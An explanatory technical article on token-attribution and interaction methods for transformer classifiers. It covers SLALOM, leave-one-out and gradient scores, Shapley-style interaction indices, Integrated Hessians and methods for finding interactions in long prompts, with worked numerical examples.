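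In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion about counting. Without position information, a transformer layer has the same output for a sequence and for that sequence written twice. A simple signal marking the last position removes this obstacle. However, when they trained small transformers to count, the error grew with vocabulary size and rose sharply on sequences longer than those in training.

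A better reply would therefore be that transformers with positional embeddings can represent additive models but tend not to learn them. Leemann and colleagues tested this empirical claim on unmodified models with positional embeddings.

### Training on a rule that adds up

They generated texts from ten words with fixed weights. "Perfect" had a weight of 1.5, "best" 1.0 and "good" 0.6, while "worst", "bad" and "ok" had the corresponding negative weights. "The", "we", "movie" and "watch" had a weight of zero. They added up the weights in each text to get its log-odds of being positive, then drew a positive or negative label at random using those odds. Texts averaged 15 words and had at most 30.

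They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on this data, then tested them on inputs that repeated the word "perfect" different numbers of times. The correct log-odds rise by 1.5 with each copy, but the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, and adding layers did not help. Ordinary fully connected networks learned the linear relationship with some error.

Results for a four-layer BERT show the pattern:

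| Text | Correct log-odds | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| perfect | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| worst | −1.5 | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −3.0 | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0 | 0.0 |

No additive model fits BERT's outputs, even with separate weights for each position. The first two rows require "perfect" to contribute 0 in second position. "Worst perfect" should then have the same output as "worst", −2.6, but BERT outputs 0.0. The average of 2.5 and −2.6 is −0.05, very close to BERT's output.

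However, the test texts were very different from the training texts. Fewer than 2 in 10,000 training texts would have had five words or fewer, and a text made up entirely of "perfect" would have been rarer still. Most training texts were close to 15 words long, so a model that averaged the weights and multiplied by 15 would have done fairly well on them. Learning the effect of length would have improved the transformers' performance in training only a little. The experiment still shows that they learned something like an average, while other networks trained on the same data learned the sum.

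A comparison on ordinary texts is more informative. Leemann and colleagues drew 10,000 new texts in the same way as the training data and fitted simple surrogate models to the transformers' outputs. One of these was SLALOM, the weighted-average model that they propose as an alternative to additive scores. The table gives the mean squared error in log-odds for two-layer models:

| | Linear model | SLALOM |
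|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.284 | 0.099 |
| DistilBERT | 0.326 | 0.168 |
| GPT-2 | 0.248 | 0.222 |

SLALOM had about a third of the linear model's error on BERT, but the difference on GPT-2 was small. An additive model with separate weights for each position did worse than the linear model, even though the linear model is a special case of it. The extra error probably comes from the penalty on large weights that the researchers used to stabilize the fit.

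### A value and an importance for each token

SLALOM stands for Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model. It gives each token t a value v(t) and an importance s(t). The log-odds are an average of the values, with weights that come from the importances:

$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

A token's value is the output when it is the only token. Its importance, s, determines how much weight that value gets when there are other tokens. Only differences in importance matter, because adding the same number to every s leaves the weights unchanged.

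Take a review with three words:

| Word | s | v | Weight α | Leave-one-out score | Score without "terrible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | 3 | −4 | 0.876 | −6.03 | |
| great | 1 | 3 | 0.118 | 0.83 | 2.38 |
| the | −2 | 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.02 | −0.12 |

The output is −3.14 with all the words and −3.97 without "great", so "great" scores 0.83. If we remove "terrible" first, the attention weight of "great" rises from 0.118 to 0.953 and the output becomes 2.88. Removing "great" as well leaves only "the", with an output of 0.5, so "great" now scores 2.38, even though its value and importance have not changed. The increase in its score equals the magnitude of the second difference of "terrible" and "great", which is −1.56.

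The score of "the" changes sign. Its value of 0.5 is above the average while "terrible" is present and below it afterwards.

A general formula explains these changes. When word i goes, the other weights grow by a factor of 1/(1 − α_i), and the output becomes (F − α_i v_i)/(1 − α_i). Subtracting this from F gives

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{\alpha_i\,(v_i - F)}{1 - \alpha_i}$$

A word's leave-one-out score depends on how far its value is from the average of the whole text. A positive word can therefore have a negative score in a very positive review.

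Removing a word can also reverse the ranking of the others. Let "terrible" have e^s = 20 and v = −4, "good" e^s = 4 and v = 1, and "superb" e^s = 1 and v = 3:

| Word | Score in the full text | Score without "terrible" |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.75 | −1.6 |
| superb | 0.25 | 0.4 |

"Good" offsets "terrible" more than "superb" does because it has a larger weight. Once "terrible" is removed, "good" lowers the average. This reversal fails the ranking test, so no additive model can reproduce it. A plain average would pass the test, so the reversal depends on the differences in importance.

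SLALOM's parameters are easy to recover if a model follows it exactly. Single-token texts give the values, and pairs give the importances. "Terrible great" has an output of −3.17, which is 88% of the way from the value of "great" (3) to the value of "terrible" (−4), so "terrible" has a weight of 0.88. The two importances therefore differ by ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. Recovering the parameters for a vocabulary of m tokens takes 2m − 1 runs of the model.

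Real models follow SLALOM only approximately, and this calculation magnifies small errors, so Leemann and colleagues fit the parameters to many outputs instead. A fast version, SLALOM-eff, uses random pairs of tokens from the text. A more accurate version, SLALOM-fidel, uses copies of the text with up to five tokens missing.

Looking at value and importance separately can reveal patterns that can't be seen in a single score. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it. In a case study on a BERT sentiment classifier, the researchers found that neutral words such as "somehow" and "however" had high importance and strongly negative values. They then got the classifier to label a positive review as negative by making four small edits, which included adding some of these words.

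SLALOM cannot represent every interaction, because its output is a weighted average of word values and so lies between the lowest and highest of them. It can represent redundant words, since "superb" and "brilliant" with a value of 1 each also give 1 together. But if "not" alone gives −0.5 and "good" alone gives 2, SLALOM cannot give "not good" −1.5. If "hot" and "dog" each give 0 alone, it cannot give "hot dog" 1. Real transformers can represent such phrases because their later layers work on vectors that already combine several words. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM does not cover the meaning of phrases.

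### The gradient of an average

To get a gradient score from SLALOM, Leemann and colleagues add a number λ_i for each word, which is 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent:

$$F(\lambda) = \frac{A}{B}, \qquad A = \sum_j \lambda_j e^{s_j} v_j, \qquad B = \sum_j \lambda_j e^{s_j}$$

Setting λ_i to zero removes the word from both sums, which amounts to deleting it. By the quotient rule,

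$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial \lambda_i} = \frac{e^{s_i} v_i B - A e^{s_i}}{B^2} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{B}\left(v_i - \frac{A}{B}\right)$$

When every λ equals 1, the gradient is α_i(v_i − F), the word's attention weight times its distance from the average. The leave-one-out score is the same quantity divided by 1 − α_i. The gradient therefore approximates the leave-one-out score well for words with small weights but is much too small for a word that dominates the text.

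The paper's appendix also derives α_i(v_i − F), but then drops F because it is the same for every word, and states that the gradient is proportional to v_i e^{s_i}. This step is wrong in general, because the dropped term is α_i F and α_i differs between words. The simplified form is proportional to the gradient only when F is zero, and it is certain to preserve the order of the words only in special cases, such as when all words have the same importance.

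| Word | α(v − F) | Leave-one-out | αv | v·e^s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | −0.75 | −6.03 | −3.50 | −80.3 |
| great | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 8.2 |
| the | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.07 |
| Sum | 0 | −5.18 | −3.14 | −72.1 |

All four columns rank the words in the same order here, but the sizes of the scores are very different. The gradient scores for "terrible" and "great" are almost equal in magnitude. The gradients always sum to zero because multiplying every λ by the same number leaves an average unchanged.

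The simplified form is a multiple of αv, the word's share of the output if the attention weights stay fixed. These shares add up to the output, but they do not predict how much removing a word changes it, because removal also changes the weights on the other words. Removing "great" lowers the output by 0.83, more than twice its share of 0.36.

The simplified form can also rank words in the wrong order. In a review with only "good" and "superb", with the earlier numbers, v·e^s is 4 for "good" and 3 for "superb". The gradients are −0.32 and 0.32, and the leave-one-out scores are −1.6 and 0.4. The simplified form ranks "good" first even though removing it would make the output more positive.

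The correction for shifting weights is also useful inside large models. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, study models that describe images and want to know which attention heads a generated word depends on. Blocking each head's attention to the image in turn would take too many runs, so they estimate the effect as

$$\frac{\sum_{j \in R} A_j\,(G_j - \bar G)}{1 - \sum_{j \in R} A_j}$$

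Here R is the set of blocked image tokens, A_j is the attention weight on token j, G_j is the gradient of the word's score with respect to that weight, and Ḡ is the weighted average of all the gradients. In SLALOM, G_j is the token's value and Ḡ is the output F, so the estimate for a single token exactly equals the leave-one-out score.

### Good rankings and poor predictions

Leemann and colleagues ran two tests of the explanations on real film and restaurant reviews. In the fidelity test, they removed up to ten random tokens and compared the actual change in log-odds with the change the explanation predicted. For single-score methods, the prediction is the sum of the removed tokens' scores. SLALOM-fidel had up to 70% less squared error than the next best method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output backward through the network and divides it among the inputs.

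Some of this advantage may come from the texts used to fit the model. SLALOM-fidel's training texts had up to five tokens missing and resembled the test texts, while LIME normally deletes about half of the words. Fitting an additive model to the same texts as SLALOM-fidel would show how much the softmax contributes.

The deletion test uses only the ranking. It removes the highest-scoring tokens first and measures how far the prediction falls, so a higher result is better. These are averages over BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, and the SLALOM rows use the simplified scores v·e^s:

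| | Film reviews | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.868 | 0.854 |
| SLALOM-fidel | 0.866 | 0.687 |
| SLALOM-eff | 0.852 | 0.801 |
| LRP | 0.850 | 0.788 |
| LIME | 0.731 | 0.663 |
| Gradient | 0.156 | 0.271 |

SHAP and SLALOM-fidel tie on film reviews, and SHAP is clearly ahead on restaurant reviews. They also tie at 0.032 on film reviews in an insertion test, which adds the highest-scoring tokens first. The paper's main table labels these insertion results as deletion. LIME's average on film reviews is low mostly because of GPT-2, since on BERT it scored 0.875, close to SHAP's 0.881.

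A method can do well on one test and poorly on the other because the deletion test ignores the size of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the ranking and the test result unchanged but doubles every predicted change. In "terrible great the", the test deletes "terrible" first under any scores that rank it as the most negative word. Predicting the output without both "terrible" and "great" is harder. Leave-one-out scores give a prediction of −3.14 + 6.03 − 0.83 = 2.06, but the actual output is 0.5. The error of 1.56 is the size of the second difference, which can't be read from a ranking of single words.

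*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of LRP on BERT. AttnLRP passes relevance back through the attention weights, while CP-LRP treats the weights as constants. AttnLRP does better on insertion and deletion tests, but on film reviews CP-LRP's scores correlated more strongly with leave-one-out. A deletion test may be enough for a heatmap that only has to point to the most influential words, but finding out what happens when several words are missing requires a test of the predicted outputs themselves.

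## Scores for pairs and groups of words

An explanation can report a pair's second difference next to the word scores to help readers predict what happens when both words are missing. Computed on the full text, this number covers only the case where every other word stays. It is zero for "hot" and "dog" in "a hot dog and a burger", although the two words can affect the output only together. Most methods for scoring pairs therefore use more than one context.

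### Averaging the second difference over contexts

Let T be the set of words that stay in the text besides i and j. The second difference in context T is

$$D_T(i,j) = \big[f(T \cup \{i,j\}) - f(T \cup \{j\})\big] - \big[f(T \cup \{i\}) - f(T)\big]$$

If T contains all the other words, this is the D(i, j) of the earlier sections. If T is empty, it is the term m({i, j}). The pairwise Shapley interaction index is an average over all possible contexts in a text of n words:

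$$\text{SII}(i,j) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\, D_T(i,j)$$

The weights for each context size from 0 to n − 2 add up to the same total. The result is one number per pair, interpreted like the second difference.

The index is poorly suited to dividing up the output, because the Shapley values of the single words already add up to f(N) − f(∅) and adding the pair scores to them gives the wrong total. Two later indices fix this by making the word and pair scores together add up to f(N) − f(∅). Both require the user to choose a maximum group size, which is two here, but they differ in which other properties they preserve.

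Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, require that interactions among larger groups never affect the scores of groups below the maximum size. A single word's score is therefore its effect when it is the only word, f({i}) − f(∅), and the pairs absorb everything else:

$$\text{ST}(i,j) = \frac{2}{n} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{D_T(i,j)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}}$$

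Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, instead want the scores to predict the model's output on masked texts. They choose word and pair scores so that, for any selection S, the scores of the words and pairs inside S add up to something as close as possible to f(S). This is a least-squares fit that must be exact for the full text and the empty one. With single words only, the same fit gives the Shapley values. With pairs, the pair score is

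$$\text{FS}(i,j) = 6 \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{(|T|+1)!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{(n+1)!}\, D_T(i,j)$$

All three pair scores are weighted averages of the same second differences, so the choice between them is a choice of contexts. In a 20-word text, the weights for three context sizes are:

| Other words present | 0 | 9 | 18 (full text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
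| Shapley-Taylor | 10.0% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Faith-Shap | 1.4% | 7.5% | 1.4% |

Shapley-Taylor depends mostly on short fragments, and Faith-Shap depends mostly on half-masked texts. Neither gives much weight to the original text, so D(i, j) is still the better measure of what deleting two words from that text would do.

### Three sets of scores for "not good"

In the earlier example, "good" alone has log-odds of 2, "not" alone has −0.5 and "not good" has −1.5. With only two words, the only context is the empty one, and all three indices give the pair the same score:

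| | "good" | "not" | Pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values and Shapley interaction | 0.5 | −2 | −3 | −4.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2 | −0.5 | −3 | −1.5 |
| Faith-Shap | 2 | −0.5 | −3 | −1.5 |

The first row does not add up to the output because each Shapley value already contains half of the interaction. Subtracting that half from each word's value gives 2 and −0.5 again.

The pair scores start to differ with three words. For "hot", "dog" and "burger", the output has a term of 1 for "burger", a term of 1 for "hot dog", and a three-way term of −1, since the text cannot be about food twice. An explanation that stops at pairs has no place for the three-way term and must divide it:

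| | hot | dog | burger | hot + dog | hot + burger | dog + burger | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/6 | 1/6 | 7/6 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

Every row shows that "hot" and "dog" work together and that "burger" can replace them, which neither the leave-one-out scores nor the Shapley values showed. The rows differ in how accurately they predict the model's output on masked texts. The Shapley-Taylor scores are exactly right when any one word is left unmasked and off by 1/3 when any two are. The Faith-Shap scores are off by 1/6 in all six cases, so their total squared error is half that of the Shapley-Taylor scores.

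Each side has an example in which the other's scores look wrong. Dhamdhere and colleagues use three words that add 1 each, plus a bonus of c when all three are present. Shapley-Taylor gives each word 1 and each pair c/3, as one might expect. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, for a total of 3c/2. Correcting the Shapley values for this as above gives each word 1 − c/6, which is negative when c is more than 6. (The paper has 1 − c/3, but those scores do not add up to the output.) The later Faith-Shap gives the same c/2 and 1 − c/6, so the objection applies to it too.

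The counterexample from Tsai and colleagues is a team of 11 people. Each member adds 1 to the result and friction between each pair subtracts 0.1, but a person working alone achieves nothing. Faith-Shap gives each person about 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 used to build the example. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, their result when working alone, and each pair +0.1, as if friction helped. If friction subtracts 0.2 per pair instead, the whole team's result is 0, and so is every Shapley-Taylor score.

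Averaging can also hide an interaction. Suppose the output is 1 if at least two of three words are present, and 0 otherwise. Any two of them show synergy when the third is absent (D = 1) and redundancy when it is present (D = −1), so the Shapley interaction index is 0 for every pair. Reporting the range of $D_T$ over contexts as well as its average would reveal the interaction.

### How the cost grows

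Like exact Shapley values, exact scores from any of the three indices take more than a million runs for 20 words. Larger groups don't add to that number, but they add to the length of the result and make sampling harder:

| Group size | Outputs in one difference | Groups, 20 words | Groups, 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 190 | 4,950 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,140 | 161,700 |
| 4 | 16 | 4,845 | 3,921,225 |

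In practice, software estimates the scores from a sample of selections. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) does this for interactions of any size and for all three indices. Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) note in *TN-SHAP-G* that sampling methods for graph data need thousands of model runs and that their estimates get much noisier for larger groups. Their method fits a compact surrogate model and computes the scores from it. On molecules, it matched exact Shapley values closely (cosine similarity above 0.99) with as few as 50 runs. But it assumes that atoms interact mostly with their neighbors in the molecule, and a text doesn't come with a similar graph of which words interact.

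The difficulty of computing exact interaction scores depends more on the model than on the index. *Interaction Tensor SHAP* (Hasegawa and Okada, 2025) proves that exact Shapley-Taylor scores are fast to compute in parallel if the table of all outputs f(S) factors into a chain of small tables. For more general factorizations, it proves that the problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a class of counting problems with no known efficient algorithm. A language model's outputs are not guaranteed to factor into such a chain.

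To reduce computation on text, Dhamdhere and colleagues used integrated gradients to pick out a few influential words and calculated exact pair scores only among those. This can discard words that matter through their interactions. For example, integrated gradients gives a score of zero to both words in an exclusive-or relation.

They tested a hundred film-review sentences on a convolutional network. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction between the negation and "disappointed" accounted for 0.778 of the total change in output. In a review that begins "A crisp psychological drama", "A" and "crisp" had an interaction of 0.48, although "A" had almost no effect of its own. They suggest that the network amplifies "crisp" at the start of a review. That is plausible, but the pair's score cannot separate the effect of position from the effect of the word "A". Moving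 the phrase to the middle of the sentence would separate the two effects.

### Integrated Hessians

Removal-based indices need only the model's outputs, but with access to its internals we can use second derivatives instead. The second derivative at the full text fails when the output has leveled off, as the section on additivity showed. Janizek and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging second derivatives along a path.

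Integrated gradients averages a word's gradient along a path from a baseline, here zero embeddings. The score is itself a function of the input, so one can apply integrated gradients to it again and find how much each other word contributes to it. For two different words with embeddings $v_i$ and $v_j$, this gives

$$\Gamma_{ij} = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\; v_i^\top H_{ij}(\alpha\beta\, v)\, v_j \; d\alpha\, d\beta$$

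where $H_{ij}(\alpha\beta\, v)$ is the table of second derivatives when all embeddings have shrunk by the factor αβ. $\Gamma_{ij}$ equals $\Gamma_{ji}$, and a pair's total interaction is the sum of the two. Each word also has a term $\Gamma_{ii}$ for its own effect, and all the terms together add up to the difference between the output on the text and on the baseline.

If two words are interchangeable, the output might be the smooth function 1 − e^(−5(x₁ + x₂)), where x₁ and x₂ scale their embeddings. Either word alone gives 0.993 and both give almost exactly 1, so the true second difference is −0.987. The curve is nearly flat at the full text, so the second derivative there gives an interaction of only −0.001. Integrated Hessians gives −0.94 because its path also passes through the region where the output is still rising. This is how the method could detect that "bad", "terrible", "awful"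 and "horrible" were redundant for DistilBERT, and that "not" and "bad" worked together in "this movie was not bad".

In networks built from rectified linear units, second derivatives are also zero almost everywhere along the path, so Janizek and colleagues replace each unit, after training, with softplus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape. The explanation then applies to a slightly different network from the one in use. DistilBERT already has smooth units, so it does not need this change.

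The calculation takes one extra backward pass per word at each point on the path. For a 20-word text, this is far less computation than a million forward passes, but the total still becomes large on long inputs.

A more basic problem is that part of each interaction ends up in the terms for single words. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, show this with f = x₁ + x₁x₂². The second input does nothing alone, yet Integrated Hessians credits 4/9 of the interaction x₁x₂² to it as its own effect. Another 1/9 goes to x₁, which leaves 4/9 for the pair. The same happens with "superb" and "brilliant", when either is enough for an output of 1 and the output is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂:

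| | Each word | Pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out and second difference | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Shapley values and Shapley interaction | 1/2 | −1 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Integrated Hessians | 3/4 | −1/2 | 1 |

All four rows describe the same four outputs, and each is correct by its own definition. But a reader who compares a pair score of −1/2 from one program with −1 from another could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the models differ.

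### Phrases and parse trees

Another line of work, mostly from 2018 to 2021, scores whole phrases instead of pairs. It began with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a kind of recurrent network. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced contextual decomposition, which follows a chosen phrase through the network. At every step it splits the network's internal state into two parts:

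$$h = \beta + \gamma$$

Here β is the part that comes from the phrase alone, and γ is everything that involves other words. An LSTM repeatedly multiplies numbers, and a product such as (β₁ + γ₁)(β₂ + γ₂) expands into four terms. Only β₁β₂ counts toward the phrase, and the other three go to γ. Curved functions can't be expanded this way, so the method averages each part's contribution to their output over the orders in which the parts could be added, as with Shapley values. Finally, the method applies the classifier's weights to β to get a score for the phrase.

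The interaction within a phrase is the phrase's score minus the scores of its parts. Scoring a phrase takes only one modified forward pass, but each type of network needs its own rules for splitting the state. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2019) extended the method to other types of network and merged words step by step into larger groups, so the user sees a tree and doesn't have to choose phrases.

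In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin and colleagues (2019) argue that phrase scores should be non-additive. If a phrase's score were always the sum of its words' scores, a tree of phrases would add no information to a heatmap of the words. They also argue that a phrase's score should not depend on the particular words around it, and they show that contextual decomposition does not guarantee this. Their sampling and occlusion method replaces the words near the phrase with alternatives from a language model, measures how much the output falls when the phrase is masked, and averages the result over many samples. The method works on any classifier, including BERT.

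A score that does not depend on context is useful for finding out what a model has learned about a phrase in general, but less useful for explaining one prediction. In "a hot dog and a burger", the phrase "hot dog" makes no difference to the output, but it would get a high score if most of the sampled contexts did not mention food.

Integrated Directional Gradients, which Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese introduced in a 2021 paper of that name, scores only groups that are constituents in a parse tree, such as noun phrases. For each group, it averages the gradient in the direction of the group's embeddings along a path from a baseline, then takes the absolute value and normalizes it to get the group's own contribution. A phrase's score is the sum of the contributions of all the groups inside it. A phrase can therefore never score lower than its parts combined, so the method cannot show that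 the words in "superb, brilliant" are redundant.

LS-Tree, by Chen and Jordan (2019), also uses a parse tree, but it fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. It runs the classifier on each constituent separately, then uses least squares to find the word scores whose sums best match the outputs. For "not good", the outputs are −0.5 for "not", 2 for "good" and −1.5 for the whole phrase. The best word scores are −1.5 for "not" and 1 for "good". With these scores, the model's prediction for each constituent is off by 1, a third of the size of the interaction.

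LS-Tree locates interactions by measuring how much the fit changes when it leaves out a constituent. A large change means that the words in that constituent combine in a way their separate scores do not explain. A binary parse tree of n words has 2n − 1 constituents, so a 20-word sentence takes 39 runs. LS-Tree needs so few runs because it never tests most groups of words, and some of those groups may matter. In an entailment task, the important pair may be a word in one sentence and a word in the other, and any phrase that contains both also contains nearly everything else.

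### How one word changes another word's score

Baniecki and colleagues return to pairs with a method that extends any single-word score. They ask how much word j contributes to the score of word i. Let $a_i(S)$ be the score that some method gives to word i when only the words in S remain. The meta-attribution of j to i is

$$\mu_{j \to i} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!} \big[a_i(S \cup \{i,j\}) - a_i(S \cup \{i\})\big]$$

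The meta-attribution from word j to word i is the Shapley value of j in a game whose payoff is the score of i, with i always present. The score of i in the full text equals the score i would get as the only word plus the meta-attributions from all the other words. A reader can therefore pick a word in a heatmap and see which other words contributed to its color.

If $a_i$ is the leave-one-out score, the bracket is f(S ∪ {i, j}) − f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S ∪ {i}) + f(S), the second difference in context S. The weights are the same as before, so the meta-attribution is the pairwise Shapley interaction index. Baniecki and colleagues prove that if $a_i$ is instead the Shapley value, each direction gets half of the Shapley-Taylor score.

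In both cases $\mu_{j \to i}$ equals $\mu_{i \to j}$. Gradient-based scores can differ between the two directions, which the researchers present as an advantage. But removing "pulmonary" changes the leave-one-out score of "embolism" by exactly as much as removing "embolism" changes the score of "pulmonary", whatever the model does. Any difference between the directions therefore comes from how the gradient-based method computes its scores, and is not evidence that one word influences the other more than the reverse. The extension also keeps the original method's faults. For f = x₁ + x₁x₂², gradient times input counts the interaction three times in total, and so do its meta-attributions.

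The paper's main test on text uses eight versions of Gemma 3, a family of open language models from Google: a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version at each of four sizes (1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters). The researchers wrote 21 prompts and marked two to four interacting pairs in each, such as "not" and "bad" in "not bad". They scored prompt tokens with the relevance propagation method AttnLRP and averaged the scores over up to 100 tokens of the response. For a prompt of d tokens, they estimated the meta-attributions from 32(d − 1) maskings, or 928 for a 30-token prompt.

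One prompt asks whether a recipe with honey butter is suitable for a vegan guest. The single-token scores highlight "recipe", "vegan" and "butter", while the meta-attributions add two pairs, "is" with "vegan" and "honey" with "butter". In a prompt about a chest scan that shows no pulmonary embolism, the strongest pairs include "chest" with "ct", but also "class" with "ify", the two tokens of "classify". The last pair is unsurprising because a model needs both halves of a word. Grouping tokens into words first would keep such pairs from filling the top of the list.

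The researchers checked how many of the marked pairs ranked among the top 15% or less of all pairs. The single-token baseline scored a pair by adding the two tokens' scores and taking the absolute value, so positive and negative scores canceled out. The researchers deliberately chose this baseline because it reflects what single-token scores miss, but this makes it weak for exactly the pairs under study. The marked pairs also reflect which words people expect to interact, and the model may not combine the same ones. The researchers call the analysis a qualitative showcase and say that a rigorous comparison would also need faithfulness tests.

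Their results for models that match text with images are more reliable because the correct pairs are known. They put four photographs in a grid, named all four objects in the text, and measured the share of the interaction score that linked each word to the right photograph. On CLIP, three single-score methods each got 0.25, the same as guessing, presumably because they produce one map for the whole text. The meta-attribution versions of these methods got 0.84 to 0.90. Two existing methods for pairs got 0.79 and 0.86, so most of the improvement came simply from scoring pairs.

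### Comparing tokens, pairs and spans

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares how well single tokens, pairs of tokens, and pairs of spans (runs of neighboring words) work as explanations. The study is also a chapter of Sun's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, but it uses older models, BERT and the text-generating BART.

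The models worked on SNLI and on FEVER, a dataset in which they judge whether evidence supports a claim. The researchers sampled 4,000 examples from each part of each dataset and computed all three kinds of explanation from Shapley values, attention weights and integrated gradients. With two models and two datasets, this makes 12 comparisons. To build spans, they linked tokens into a network by their pair scores and ran an algorithm that finds tightly connected clusters. They allowed each explanation the same number of distinct tokens, because a list of spans would otherwise reveal more of the text.

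In one test, the researchers masked the words that an explanation ranked highest and checked whether the prediction changed. Single tokens did best in seven of the 12 comparisons and pairs in five. When the researchers kept only the highest-ranked words, spans did best in seven and single tokens in three. Spans include neighboring words that contribute little to the prediction. Masking these words therefore has little effect, but keeping them gives the model useful context when it sees only a fragment.

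They also trained a second model to predict the first model's answers, with the explanation marked in the text. The table shows how many F1 points the explanations added, averaged over the three scoring methods:

| | Tokens | Token pairs | Span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 1.7 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| BERT, FEVER | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| BART, SNLI | 5.2 | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| BART, FEVER | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.9 |

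Spans helped most, while pairs of tokens were no better on average than single tokens (3.0 points against 3.1). But when the researchers listed the explanation after the text instead of marking words in place, spans were best in only two of the six comparisons on BERT, though in all six on BART.

The study's pair scores do not measure interactions in the sense used here, so its results do not show that interactions are not worth reporting. Its Shapley-based score for a pair averages the effect of adding one token when the other is already present. In an additive model with word weights $w_i$ and $w_j$, this score is $(w_i + w_j)/4$, although the interaction is zero. Two strong, independent words would therefore rank highest. The study also considered only pairs with one token in each part of the input, which excluded pairs such as "not good" within a hypothesis. It compares ways of presenting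 important words, and scoring pairs by second differences might change the results.

### Which pairs to show

A 20-word sentence has 20 word scores and 190 pair scores, and few people will read all of them. Sun and colleagues measured how widely scores are spread within an explanation. For BERT on FEVER with Shapley-based scores, the spread was the same as that of about 16 equal scores for single tokens, about 23 for pairs, and about 16 for spans. On SNLI, BERT's pair scores were sometimes more concentrated than its single-token scores. Spread is only a rough proxy for how hard an explanation is to read, since the study had no human participants.

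People may also not recognize the pairs. On SNLI, the best agreement between BERT's span pairs and those marked by human annotators was 57.4%, compared with 33.8% for random spans and 30.2% for Shapley-based scores. Low agreement makes an explanation harder to use, but the explanation can still be right, because the model may really combine words that people would not.

The simplest remedy is to report fewer pairs. One could show the usual heatmap, let the reader select a word, and then list only the words that change its score most, as Baniecki and colleagues suggest for their method. For a reader who wants to know what would happen if several words were missing, it makes more sense to choose pairs whose second difference is large relative to the two word scores. For example, if two words each score 0.01 but their second difference is −0.4, the explanation should include the pair even though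 neither word stands out in the heatmap. The sign of an interaction alone can also help, as in Delaunay's experiment on predicting a model's decisions.

Another option is to turn the pairs into sentences. Sun describes a fact-checking system, CLUE, that extracts the strongest span pairs between a claim and two pieces of evidence, then has a language model explain its uncertainty using those pairs. People generally preferred these explanations to those from a plain prompt. The version of CLUE that kept closer to the extracted spans was more faithful to the model's uncertainty, while the version with more freedom was more helpful to readers.

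The best unit also depends on the task. Another experiment in the thesis used the three kinds of explanation to guide a model's written justifications. On a version of SNLI, where the answer depends on relations between two sentences, pairs and spans improved faithfulness most. Single tokens worked best on a task of choosing which of two statements makes sense.

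## Finding interactions in long prompts

A prompt of 100 words contains 4,950 pairs of words, few enough to check one by one, but more than 75 million groups of five. A 400-word film review has 79,800 pairs and about 83 billion groups of five. Kang and colleagues put the practical limit of earlier interaction scores at about 20 words, because those methods check every group up to a chosen size.

### Why a search can work at all

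A search can skip most groups of words if a model's interactions are sparse and hierarchical. Interactions are sparse when only a few groups, usually small ones, have a noticeable joint effect. They are hierarchical when a large group that matters usually contains smaller groups that also matter. For example, if "not", "very" and "good" have a strong three-way interaction, "not" and "good" probably interact as a pair too. A program can therefore build up large groups from smaller ones.

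*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) found that only a small fraction of interactions in language models are large and that the vast majority are close to zero. SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, relies on this sparsity. Its successor, ProxySPEX, also uses hierarchy and needs about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX.

### The Fourier expansion

Both methods write the output as a Fourier expansion. In signal processing, this expresses a sound as a sum of waves. Here it expresses the outputs f(S) as a sum of patterns that switch between +1 and −1 as words come and go:

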